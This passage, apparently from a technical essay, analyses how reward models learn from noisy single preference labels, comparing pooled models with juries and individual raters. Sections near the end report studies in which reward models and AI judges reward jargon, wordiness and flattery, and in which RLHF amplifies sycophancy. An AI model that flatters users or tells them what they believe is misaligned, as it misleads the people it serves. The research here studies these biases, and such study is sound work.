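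The agreement rate of a perfect model is a better standard when labels are noisy. If raters are right 75% of the time on every item, a perfect model matches 75% of new labels. A model that gets an item wrong has a 25% chance of matching a new label on it, so a model that matches 73% of new labels overall is wrong on 4% of items.

Sun and colleagues also varied the noise experimentally. An existing reward model supplied the true scores, and simulated raters followed the rater-scaled formula, σ(βΔ). Six values of β produced error rates from 5% to 38%. At each error rate, the researchers trained new reward models on 40,000 labels, using responses from six language models and prompts from two datasets. They then had each reward model pick the best of many responses to new prompts and measured how much the true score improved.

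More noise reduced the improvement, as the table above would suggest for a fixed number of labels. If every pair were equally hard, a majority would need about 70 comparable labels to be 98% accurate at the highest noise level, compared with three at the lowest. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, better results came from a simpler classifier, which looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. At a medium noise level, this classifier beat Bradley-Terry with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels.

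These experiments measure how much harm noise does, but they don't test whether human errors are this kind of noise. A simulated rater's chance of erring depended only on the difference in score, so every error was idiosyncratic by design.

### Models that beat every expert they learned from

A majority can be more accurate than any of its members, so a model that imitates a crowd might also be more accurate than anyone in it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is named for cases in which a model trained on several experts' choices outperforms the best of them.

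In their theory, a randomly chosen expert answers each question, as in single labeling. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities. If it draws its answers at random from those probabilities, it does exactly as well as the average expert and can't beat the best one. But a language model's *temperature* setting controls how often it chooses less likely answers. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, which is the one that would get the most votes from the experts.

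Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if this vote beats the best expert. The vote does so, for example, when the data come from a single expert who sometimes answers at random. It also does so when each expert knows one area and guesses elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two areas.

A reward model always picks the response it scores higher, like sampling at a temperature of zero. Suppose the model has learned that 75% of raters choose the better response. By always picking the more probable response, it is right every time, whereas picking each response with its predicted probability would make it right 75% of the time, like a single rater.

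The main test used chess games from Lichess, a free online server that recorded about a billion games from January to October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move from the text of the game so far. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. None of them saw a board, a list of the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get a rating.

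At the ordinary temperature of 1, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 were no stronger than the best players they had learned from. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the first model about 500 points above its best training players, a lead that normally means scoring about 95% against the weaker player. Lowering the temperature raised that model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. Such uneven gains would be expected if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders.

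The third model didn't rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random slips. If so, the mistakes that remain at 1500 are mostly ones that players share. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, but players who make fewer mistakes of any kind will also choose more similar moves. Alternatively, a small model that plays without seeing the board may be unable to play much above 1500, where the other two models also stopped.

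A simulation in the same paper is closer to single labeling. Five simulated experts divided 10,000 examples among themselves, with one label per example, and each used their own distorted version of the correct rule. At low temperature, a model trained on these labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large. Each expert repeated the same kind of mistake, but the mistakes differed between experts, so the vote could still cancel them.

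*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with facts about a fictional world. Each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

False beliefs about a fictional person's birthplace can be spread over many places, so 20 experts who know the answer can outnumber the supporters of any other answer. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so a correct minority can't win the vote. If raters are right 20% of the time, the wrong answer gets 80% of the votes.

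Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who know about different topics and write more about what they know. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. A developer could imitate this by sending legal questions to lawyers. The competence condition would then apply to the lawyers, and it wouldn't matter if most of the other raters shared a misconception about the law.

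### Why agreement understates a good model

Developers often measure a reward model by how frequently it agrees with raters, and many treat the raters' agreement with each other as the highest score possible. That is a mistake when the errors are idiosyncratic. If the model is right with probability m, a rater is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = mr + (1 − m)(1 − r).

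A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a rater who is right 75% of the time on 70% of items (0.675 + 0.025). Two such raters agree with each other on 62.5%, and even a perfect model would agree with each of them on only 75%. The 90% model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as either rater, even though its 70% agreement rate looks mediocre.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows that a model trained on one label per item can agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other. Two simulated raters each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. The raters' choices depended on one feature and on chance. A logistic regression agreed with the raters at a kappa of 0.35, while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.16. The paper also cites an earlier review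 that found the same pattern in 20 real systems.

In more realistic versions of the simulation, the model could still do better when the two raters had different thresholds for the same answer. It did worse when a hidden second feature mattered enough to the raters' choices, because the raters then agreed with each other for a reason the model couldn't learn.

A developer can also work backward from agreement to accuracy. If two raters agree on a fraction B of items and the model agrees with a rater on a fraction A, the formula above gives

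r = ½(1 + √(2B − 1)) and m = ½(1 + (2A − 1) / (2r − 1)).

If B is 62.5% and A is 70%, these equations give 75% and 90%. They assume that every item has a correct answer, that all items are equally hard, and that raters are equally competent and usually right. They also assume that raters' errors are independent of one another and of the model's. The comparison must use labels that weren't in the model's training data.

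Unequal difficulty can make the equations underestimate or overestimate a model's accuracy. In Richie and colleagues' first simulation, a model that always chose the more probable label would make no mistakes, but the equations would put its accuracy at about 92%. Suppose instead that half the items are obvious to everyone and the other half are so hard that the raters and the model all guess. The model is then right on 75% of items, but the equations give 85%. Shared errors can make the estimate much worse, as a later section explains.

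*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives two limits from weaker assumptions. The raters' average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement over all pairs of raters, counting each rater's agreement with themselves as 100%. This holds if one rater's being right never makes another less likely to be right. The model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the panel's majority. For two-way comparisons, this holds if the model is right at least half the time on items that the panel gets wrong.

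If seven raters are each right 75% of the time, the first limit caps their average accuracy at 82%. A model that is right 90% of the time would agree with the majority of these seven on 84% of items, so by the second limit it is at least 84% accurate. A developer with enough items could therefore conclude that the model is better than the average rater without knowing any correct answers. Five raters wouldn't be enough, because the limits would be 84% for the raters and 82% for the model. Xu and colleagues used this method to conclude that several existing models for classifying sentiment and logical inference were very probably better than the average annotator. But the second assumption fails for a model that has learned the panel's mistakes.

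### Reward models compared with real raters and panels

While developing InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI researchers checked whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Most of what the models learned applied to new raters, since they predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters they hadn't trained on, compared with 72.4% for raters they had.

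The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Under all the assumptions above, this would make the raters right about 84% of the time, and the reward models' agreement with new raters would make the models right about 79% of the time. By this rough estimate, pooling didn't quite make up for asking only one person about each comparison.

Stiennon and colleagues compared their larger reward model with both individual raters and panels. Each panel had at least three raters and excluded the rater it was being compared with. The table shows how often each pair agreed, with standard errors for the panel comparisons.

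| Summaries compared | Two raters | Model and rater | Rater and panel | Model and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, from a smaller language model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 72.5% ± 3.8 |
| Reddit, from a larger language model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 77.8% ± 10.0 |
| Reddit, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 75.0% ± 9.8 |
| News articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% ± 6.8 | 80.0% ± 6.1 |

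The reward model agreed with individual raters about as often as those raters agreed with each other. It agreed with the panel more often than a single rater did in three of the four sets, but those three comparisons are very imprecise. An average that gives more weight to the more precise results puts the model's lead over a single rater at less than one percentage point, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

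For the first set, the researchers also judged the summaries. They agreed with a single rater 77.7% of the time, with the reward model 78.0% and with the panel 84.4%. If the researchers' choices are a reasonable guide to the correct answers, the reward model's pooled judgment was about as accurate as one rater's vote and less accurate than a panel of three or more.

A smaller reward model trained on the same comparisons agreed with individual raters on 65.8% of this set, five percentage points less than the larger one. More capable models can evidently learn more from the same noisy labels, so these 2020 results may understate what a current reward model would achieve.

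The reward model's accuracy also varied with the kind of item. In another test, people edited summaries to improve them, and Stiennon and colleagues asked other raters to choose between the original and the edited version. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and raters did so 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred the edited version 66.0% of the time and raters 76.2%. Independent noise in the labels wouldn't explain why the model's rate was so far below the raters' only when the edit shortened the summary.

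Some recent studies make similar comparisons for AI judges, which score responses but may not have been trained on single preference labels. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automated judge scored 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa with individual raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between raters. Its kappa with their majority was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. The agreement formula predicts this pattern for a good judge and noisy raters, because the majority is a more accurate standard than any one rater.

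Measuring raters by their agreement with a majority can favor those whose votes helped form it. In *$R^3$* (2026), three people and three AI models scored 100 responses from a model used in research on robot reasoning. The people agreed with their own majority on an average of 94.7 responses, while the AI models agreed with it on 90 to 93. But each person had cast one of the three votes. If every response had a majority, two people agreed with each other on only about 89 responses on average. The AI models may therefore have been as accurate as the people.

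*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared scores from reward models and AI judges with people's average ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The scores matched the averages less well when people disagreed about an answer. Idiosyncratic noise could cause this by making the averages less reliable, but so could real differences in taste.

A small panel can still do much better than reward models on the items that are hardest for the models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 items that its ten best reward models most often got wrong on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with reference labels. Three doctoral students in language processing judged each item, and their majority agreed with the reference label on 98% of them. Because the researchers selected items that the models had failed, this doesn't show how a panel and a reward model would compare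 on ordinary items. It does show that a few experts can together judge most of these hard items correctly.

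## Item-specific errors and item-specific truths

When raters' errors are idiosyncratic, the majority is right on every item, so a model can safely treat an item like others with the same features. But some items are exceptions. People who can name most capitals tend to get Australia's wrong. An answer that cites a source is usually better than one that doesn't, but sometimes the source doesn't exist. A model that learns from other items will miss these exceptions, and will do worse on them than a jury if the jury gets them right.

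### The part of a vote that features miss

Suppose an item's features favor its first response, and let pᵢ be that response's vote share. The log-odds of a vote for it have two parts:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = f(xᵢ) + uᵢ.

The part f(xᵢ) comes from the average vote share among all items with the same features. It is also the score difference that a well-trained Bradley-Terry model predicts. The *remainder* uᵢ is whatever sets item i apart from those other items.

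For example, suppose 80% of raters prefer the favored response on four fifths of the items, but only 20% prefer it on the other fifth. The average vote share is 68%, so f is 0.75. The remainder is +0.63 on most items and −2.14 on the other fifth, where it reverses the majority.

One label per item isn't enough to identify the remainder. An item drawn at random from this group gets a label for the favored response with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The labels would have the same distribution if every item had a vote share of 68%. A label for the other response could mean that the item is unusual or that the rater made a mistake.

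The same problem arises with coins. If someone flips a thousand coins once each and half land heads, the coins could all be fair, or half could have two heads and half two tails. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) show in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that t flips per coin carry information only about the first t moments of the coins' biases (the average bias, the average squared bias, and so on). One flip per coin therefore reveals only the average. However many coins there are, any method of estimating the set of biases from single flips will be off by more than 25 percentage points on average for some collection of coins.

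*Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) illustrates this with six observations, three yes and three no. Any mixture of two groups whose probabilities of yes average one half fits them equally well.

Comparing items with different features can hint at reversed majorities. If a fifth of all items have them, the favored response's share of the labels levels off well below 100%, even when the features favor it overwhelmingly. But careless raters produce the same ceiling in the Crowd-BT formula, so the ceiling doesn't show which of the two caused it.

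### Three datasets that look the same

In each of three large hypothetical datasets, the features suggest one answer to each item, and 68% of the labels agree with it. In case A, the suggested answer is always correct, but a fifth of the items are traps that mislead most raters. In case B, raters are equally accurate on every item, but a fifth of the items are exceptions, whose correct answer is the opposite of the suggested one. In case C, there are no traps or exceptions, and the raters are less accurate.

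| | Case A: traps | Case B: exceptions | Case C: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often raters are right | 20% on a fifth of items, 80% on the rest | 80% on every item | 68% on every item |
| Items on which the suggested answer is correct | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Labels that favor the suggested answer | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy of one label | 68% | 80% | 68% |
| Accuracy of a large panel | 80% | 100% | 100% |
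| Accuracy of an ideal pooled model | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The ideal pooled model, which has unlimited data, always picks the suggested answer because most labels on similar items favor it. It makes the same choices in all three cases, so its score differs between them only because the correct answers differ.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) gives an example that fits case A. People do well when choosing between Oslo and Copenhagen as the capital of Norway, but many choose Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia. Suppose a reward model's features include whether a response matches an encyclopedia. From labels on Norway, Peru and Japan, it learns that the matching response usually wins, so it picks Canberra even if most raters chose Sydney. A jury of any size would probably pick Sydney.

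In an example of case B, raters compare an answer that cites a source with one that doesn't. The answer with the source is better 80% of the time. In the other comparisons the source is fake, and four raters in five notice. A model that can't look up sources favors the answers with fake ones too, while a jury would catch nearly all of them. Pooling doesn't improve on a single label, since both are right 80% of the time. If raters were right 90% of the time, the developer would do better to use the raw labels than the model's predictions.

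Cases A and B have the same vote share on every item, so no number of extra raters would distinguish them. A second label per item would distinguish both from case C.

### Who is right when the model and the panel disagree

Real datasets can contain both traps and exceptions. Let a be the share of items on which the model is right and the panel is wrong, and b the share on which the panel is right and the model is wrong. On all other items they give the same answer, so

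panel accuracy − model accuracy = b − a.

A developer who wants to replace a jury with a pooled model therefore needs to know which tends to be right when the two disagree, but single labels contain no information about this.

Other evidence includes exceptions, such as the RewardBench items that good reward models got wrong and three doctoral students got right. But the researchers had picked those items because models failed on them, and a similar search for jury failures would find traps. In Stiennon and colleagues' main set of Reddit summaries, researchers sided with small panels more often than with the reward model. That suggests b was larger than a, although a 2020 model trained on limited data would also have made mistakes that an ideal one wouldn't.

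Sometimes the jury and the model are both wrong. The innocent defendant who looks like the murderer in the security footage misleads the jury, and he would also mislead a model whose features included that resemblance. Pooling avoids this kind of error only if the model's features point to the correct answer while something else about the item misleads the raters.

Which items count as unusual also depends on the model. A reward model that could look up sources would detect the fake ones, and case B's exceptions would become ordinary items. But better features can do harm in case A. Reward models are trained to predict what raters choose, so one that learned to identify the questions people get wrong would start to score Sydney above Canberra. Richer features therefore bring a pooled model closer to the jury's verdicts, whether the jury is right or wrong.

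### What training does with the remainder

A large neural network can memorize an unusual label instead of ignoring it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small language model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each comparison included in 20 of them. To find out which comparisons the models memorized, they measured how much more probability the 20 models trained on a comparison gave to the person's choice than the other five did. They did this for PRISM and for part of Community Alignment.

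The models predicted most choices well whether or not they had trained on them. On PRISM, the comparisons that they predicted much better after training on them tended to be ones where the person had chosen a very short response, sometimes a single word. The models had learned that longer responses usually win. They could reproduce exceptions from their training data but tended to get new ones wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same with refusals, which models had to memorize, whereas the preference for responses that comply with a request generalized easily. On PRISM, which compares answers from 21 chatbots, the models also did especially badly on unseen comparisons where a less popular chatbot had beaten a more popular one.

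These results fit the division into f and u. The models applied the general pattern to new items and stored departures from it individually. The study can't show whether a departure was an exception, where the short answer was better, or a mistake by the rater. Each comparison was absent from only five training runs, so the estimates for individual comparisons are noisy.

The models memorized obvious cases as well as difficult ones. In PRISM, people also scored each response. After training on a comparison, the models reproduced the choice more confidently when the gap between the two scores was wider. The gap made little difference to their predictions for unseen comparisons unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they would like a model to predict the obvious cases from general rules and memorize the subtle ones. Part of the effect may come from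 the training procedure, which used the PRISM scores directly, but a similar relationship appeared in Community Alignment, where the models had no access to such scores.

Memorization can also severely degrade a reward model. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model trained on the same data a second time. Cohere therefore trained its model first with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on about 350,000 better ones. With fewer passes, a model has less opportunity to memorize labels, including the correct labels on exceptions.

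A memorized label is only as accurate as a single vote. In cases A and C, memorizing every label would lower a model's accuracy on its training items from 100% to 68%, while in case B accuracy would stay at 80%. Memorization also doesn't help with new responses in reinforcement learning, because they have no labels from which the model could learn their remainders. A jury could still read each new item, if the developer could afford one.

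Some methods try to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that a rater forms a true preference and that the label then flips with a probability ε that depends on the item. If p is the probability that the true preference favors a response, this is the Crowd-BT formula with an error rate for each item instead of each rater.

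Their method estimates ε from the responses' lengths, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and how far apart the model being trained currently scores them. If the estimate exceeds one half, training can treat the label as evidence for the rejected response. This can correct mistakes that the chosen features predict, but it can't find case A's traps, which have the same features as other items. A label share of 68% also doesn't determine p and ε, because it fits both case B (p = 80%, ε = 20%) and case C (p = 100%, ε = 32%).

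The same ambiguity arises with image labels. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that error rates that vary freely between images are unidentifiable. They therefore assume that similar images have similar error rates, on the grounds that people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in the same way. This assumption is often reasonable, but it rules out item-specific errors in advance.

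*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that ordinary training forces a reward model to memorize errors on items where labels are usually wrong, because the wrong labels dominate the training signal. This is true if the model can treat such an item separately from similar ones. In case A, an ideal model that relies on shared features would not memorize the errors, because the correct labels on similar items outweigh the wrong ones. Relying on shared features also makes it overrule correct labels in case B.

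### Hard items and misleading items

The traps in case A are misleading items, on which raters are right less than half the time, whereas on hard items they are right only slightly more than half the time. A single rater may find both kinds equally confusing, but adding raters makes the verdict more accurate on hard items and less accurate on misleading ones.

Hard items mostly need more votes. If 52% of raters choose correctly, a majority vote needs about 2,600 people to be right 98% of the time. A panel of five would be right only about 54% of the time. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face, found that combining judgments helped most on items that about 70% of individuals got right. Easier items left little room for improvement, and when individual accuracy was near chance, the vote stayed close to a tie.

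Pooling may help more than a panel on the hardest items. Suppose two summaries differ only in a technical detail that nobody on the panel understands. Each vote then has a 50% chance of being right, and so does the majority vote of any odd-sized panel. A reward model could still get the item right if it had learned to prefer accuracy from labels on clearer items and its features showed which summary was accurate.

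Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, proved a jury theorem that allows for misleading items. It assumes that, on any given item, raters err independently and have the same probability of being right, called their competence. Competence can vary across items and fall below one half, but for any ε > 0, a competence of ½ + ε must be at least as common as ½ − ε. For instance, items that raters get right 70% of the time must be at least as common as items they get right 30% of the time.

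Under these conditions, larger panels are more accurate, but their accuracy approaches 100% only if raters are better than chance on every item. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large panel's accuracy approaches the share of items on which raters are better than chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. Case A satisfies the conditions because a competence of 80% is four times as common as a competence of 20%. The table shows how accurate panels of different sizes would be.

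| Raters per item | Case A: traps | Case B: exceptions | Case C: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 74% | 90% | 76% |
| 5 | 77% | 94% | 81% |
| 11 | 79% | 99% | 90% |
| Very many | 80% | 100% | 100% |

With three raters, cases A and C differ by only two percentage points. In case A, three raters already achieve most of the possible improvement, but a developer who checked small panels against reliable answers and saw accuracy rise from 68% to about 75% could easily conclude that a bigger panel would remove the remaining errors.

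Condorcet's original theorem would predict that the majority is almost certainly right in case A, because the average rater is right 68% of the time. The prediction fails because raters tend to be wrong on the same items, the traps. If one rater gets a randomly chosen item wrong, another rater gets it wrong half the time, compared with 32% of the time overall. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence. Raters are competent across all items but their errors are correlated, whereas their errors within one item may be independent but they aren't competent on every item.

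If competence doesn't lean toward the truth in the required way, a large panel can be worse than a small one. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, show that a moderate-sized group is often best when easy tasks are more common than misleading ones and people are further above chance on the easy tasks than below it on the misleading ones. For example, suppose raters are right 90% of the time on 60% of items and 40% of the time on the rest. One rater is right 70% of the time and a majority of three 72%, but a very large panel is right on only 60% of items. A few extra votes are enough to get nearly all the easy items right, and further votes mainly make the panel more likely to be wrong on the rest.

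In this example, a jury is less accurate than one person, so a pooled model could match the jury's accuracy and still be less accurate than the raw labels.

Some items mislead most people. Koriat asked people which of two irregular lines was longer and which of two shapes was larger, and included some pairs chosen to mislead. Individuals were right slightly over 80% of the time on pairs that most people judged correctly, and about 26% of the time on pairs that most people got wrong. The results were similar when people judged the same kinds of pairs in two sessions a week apart, so chance alone can't explain the misleading pairs.

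Koriat selected the misleading items deliberately, so these numbers don't show how common such items are. Koriat (2018) argues that people are adapted to the world around them, so a representative sample of questions tends to favor the correct answer. The responses in preference datasets, however, come from language models trained to produce text that people like, which may make convincing mistakes more common than they are in everyday questions.

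Asking raters how confident they are wouldn't expose the misleading items. Koriat paired people and took the more confident person's answer. On ordinary items, that answer was right 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better member of the pair. On misleading items, it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the better member. People were more confident in answers that more of the others gave, even though nobody knew what the others had chosen.

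A developer might still learn about the remainder from raters' confidence, or from something that reflects it. *ResponseRank* uses the fact that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. It compares response times only within a group, such as one person's labels, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to reach the same accuracy. If response times follow the vote share, a quick choice of the response that the features disfavor suggests an unusual item. It wouldn't show whether the item was a trap or an exception, since raters could choose quickly in either case.

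### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Reversed majorities may also appear in real preference data. Jha found that on 2,885 MultiPref items, 27.6% of the dataset, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these items (about 265), and they gave different verdicts on 23.6% if ties count as a verdict. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar items.

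It is tempting to read this as evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things, or that one group falls for traps that the other avoids. But how many reversals would chance produce? Leave ties aside and suppose that all four raters are right with probability p, independently of each other. If both groups are unanimous, the probability that they picked opposite winners is

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)².

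This equals 9.2% when p is about 82%, close to the 83% estimated earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' raters. Exactly one group called a tie on 14.4% of the 2,885 items. Leaving these out raises the reversal rate to 10.7%, which lowers the estimate of p only slightly, to about 80%. So ordinary, fairly careful raters could produce all the reversals even if the groups did not differ.

Variation in difficulty could also explain how often the two groups pick opposite winners. If both groups are unanimous on an item where every vote is a coin toss, they pick opposite winners half the time. The observed rate would appear if 18% of the 2,885 items were like this and everyone agreed on the others.

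Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous items are probably easier than average. But the 265 reversed items behind that figure are only 2.5% of the full dataset. On items that were not unanimous, at least one group was split, so its verdict depends on the researcher's tie-breaking rule. Depending on that rule, the reversal rate for the whole dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%.

A better test would use the items on which the four raters split two to two. Four people can divide into pairs in three ways, and only one of them puts the experts against the crowdworkers. If the groups don't differ, that division should account for a third of the evenly split items, however hard each item is. There should then be about 530 items on which each group was split, alongside the 265 reversals. A much smaller number would show that the groups differ. The published labels would allow this count, but Jha doesn't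 report it.

Other results in the same study suggest at least some real difference between the two groups. Switching from crowdworkers to experts changed the six chatbots' win rates by between −2.8 and +2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The chatbots appear in about 3,500 comparisons each on average, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly one point. Three AI judges also agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Noisier expert labels could produce such a gap even if the two groups had the same taste. Jha considered label noise as an explanation but withdrew it, because the gap should then have been larger for the more consistent judges, and it was smaller. Some of the 265 reversals may therefore be genuine, but the data don't show how many, or which group was right.

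Despite the reversals, the two groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Averaging over thousands of items mostly cancels the reversals if they don't consistently favor one chatbot. But the identical ranking is weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter. Two chatbots were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the items, at least one chatbot changed rank 28% of the time. With ten chatbots spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated probability of a change is 86%, and with twenty it is almost 100%.

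Jha suggests that reward-model training is less safe than a ranking because it uses the label on each item, but both average over items. With enough data, reversals unrelated to the features cancel out like noise, while those that follow the features remain. For example, if crowdworkers preferred confident answers and experts preferred cautious ones, a reward model trained on either group's labels would learn that group's preference and apply it to every new item.

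## Shared errors that a reward model learns as preferences

A reward model can average out traps that look like ordinary items, but not shared errors. If most raters are too easily impressed by confident answers, their labels lean toward those answers on thousands of items. The model then learns to reward confidence just as it learns to penalize invented facts.

### Quality plus a lean

Sun and colleagues assume that raters' personal biases are independent, but raters may have part of the bias in common. Call this common part the *lean*. If r is a response's true score and ℓ is the amount that raters add to it, perhaps because it is long, a rater prefers the first response with probability

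σ((r₁ + ℓ₁) − (r₂ + ℓ₂)).

This is still a Bradley-Terry model, but its scores are r + ℓ, quality plus the shared lean. A reward model that can represent these scores converges to them as the data grow, so more comparisons reduce the noise but not the lean. The labels don't show which part of a score is quality, because raters with no lean would make the same choices if the true quality scores were r + ℓ.

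A large panel also sides with the response that has the higher r + ℓ (quality plus the raters' shared lean), so the reward model is about as accurate as a jury. But both pick the worse response whenever the lean toward it is larger than the difference in quality.

How often does that happen? Treat the quality gap, r₁ − r₂, and the difference in lean, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, as independent normal quantities that average zero. Let k be the spread (standard deviation) of the lean difference divided by the spread of the quality gap. The worse response then wins with probability

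arctan(k) / π.

This follows from plotting the lean against quality, each in units of its own spread. The points scatter evenly in every direction, and the wrong verdicts fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(k). If the lean has half the spread of quality, the model and the panel pick the worse response on 14.8% of items. The error rate is 7.8% if the lean has a quarter of the spread of quality, and 25% if the spreads are equal.

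The lean has much less effect on individual raters. The table uses assumed spreads of two points for quality and one point for the lean, on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| | No lean | With the lean |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 78% right | 75% right |
| Large panel, or a reward model with unlimited data | 100% | 85% |

Independent noise causes most of a single rater's mistakes, but the lean causes all of the panel's.

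Agreement rates wouldn't reveal the problem. Two of these raters would agree on 72% of items, as Stiennon and colleagues' raters did, and the reward model would match 79% of new labels. Applying the earlier equations, which require independent errors, to these rates would give an estimate of 95% for the model's accuracy, ten points too high.

### Telling an error from a taste

A shared tendency in raters' choices is an error only by some standard other than those choices, and studies of such tendencies differ mainly in the standard they use.

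Some studies only measure how features of responses relate to raters' choices. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than rejected ones, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, the public chatbot ranking. In a Bradley-Terry regression, the coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were each about 0.03 or less. If the length differences have a standard deviation of one, an answer longer by that amount would beat an equally strong chatbot's answer 56% of the time. Neither result shows that raters erred, because longer answers may be better.

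Rewriting an answer gets closer to isolating the feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three AI judges.

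The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. People liked lists about as much, but the experiment can't show whether this shared preference is an error, since a list may simply be easier to read. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people in more than half of the pairs. The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

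So reward models can have biases that a panel doesn't share. These probably arise because some features tend to appear alongside qualities that raters value. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Experts use jargon, so a model could learn to reward jargon from raters who were rewarding expertise, and then misjudge an answer that has the jargon without the expertise. A jury reading that answer would judge it more accurately. This evidence is limited because some of the training labels came from AI models, and three votes are only a rough guide to what a large panel would choose.

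Other studies use a standard that doesn't depend on preferences. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That is an error unless readers would rather have a false answer than a short one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with the answers' scores on a medical rubric. The winning answers were longer. They also tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of the rubric, for both short and long case descriptions.

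Agreement with the user is harder to classify. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and others of existing human preference data. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, the analysis found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Flattery alone may not have this effect on people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, they chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

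Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the human lean. Raters may choose the more supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the lean should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as in Arena Webdev Preferences, because that person is the most likely to share the prompt's misconception. Shapira and colleagues don't test this conjecture.

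### Why optimization makes a lean worse

At an error rate of 15%, most of the mistakes are on items where the two responses are close in quality, so a developer who always took the higher-scoring response would still get 89% of the improvement that a perfect judge could give. With independent normal quantities, this figure is the same when the developer picks the best of a thousand responses.

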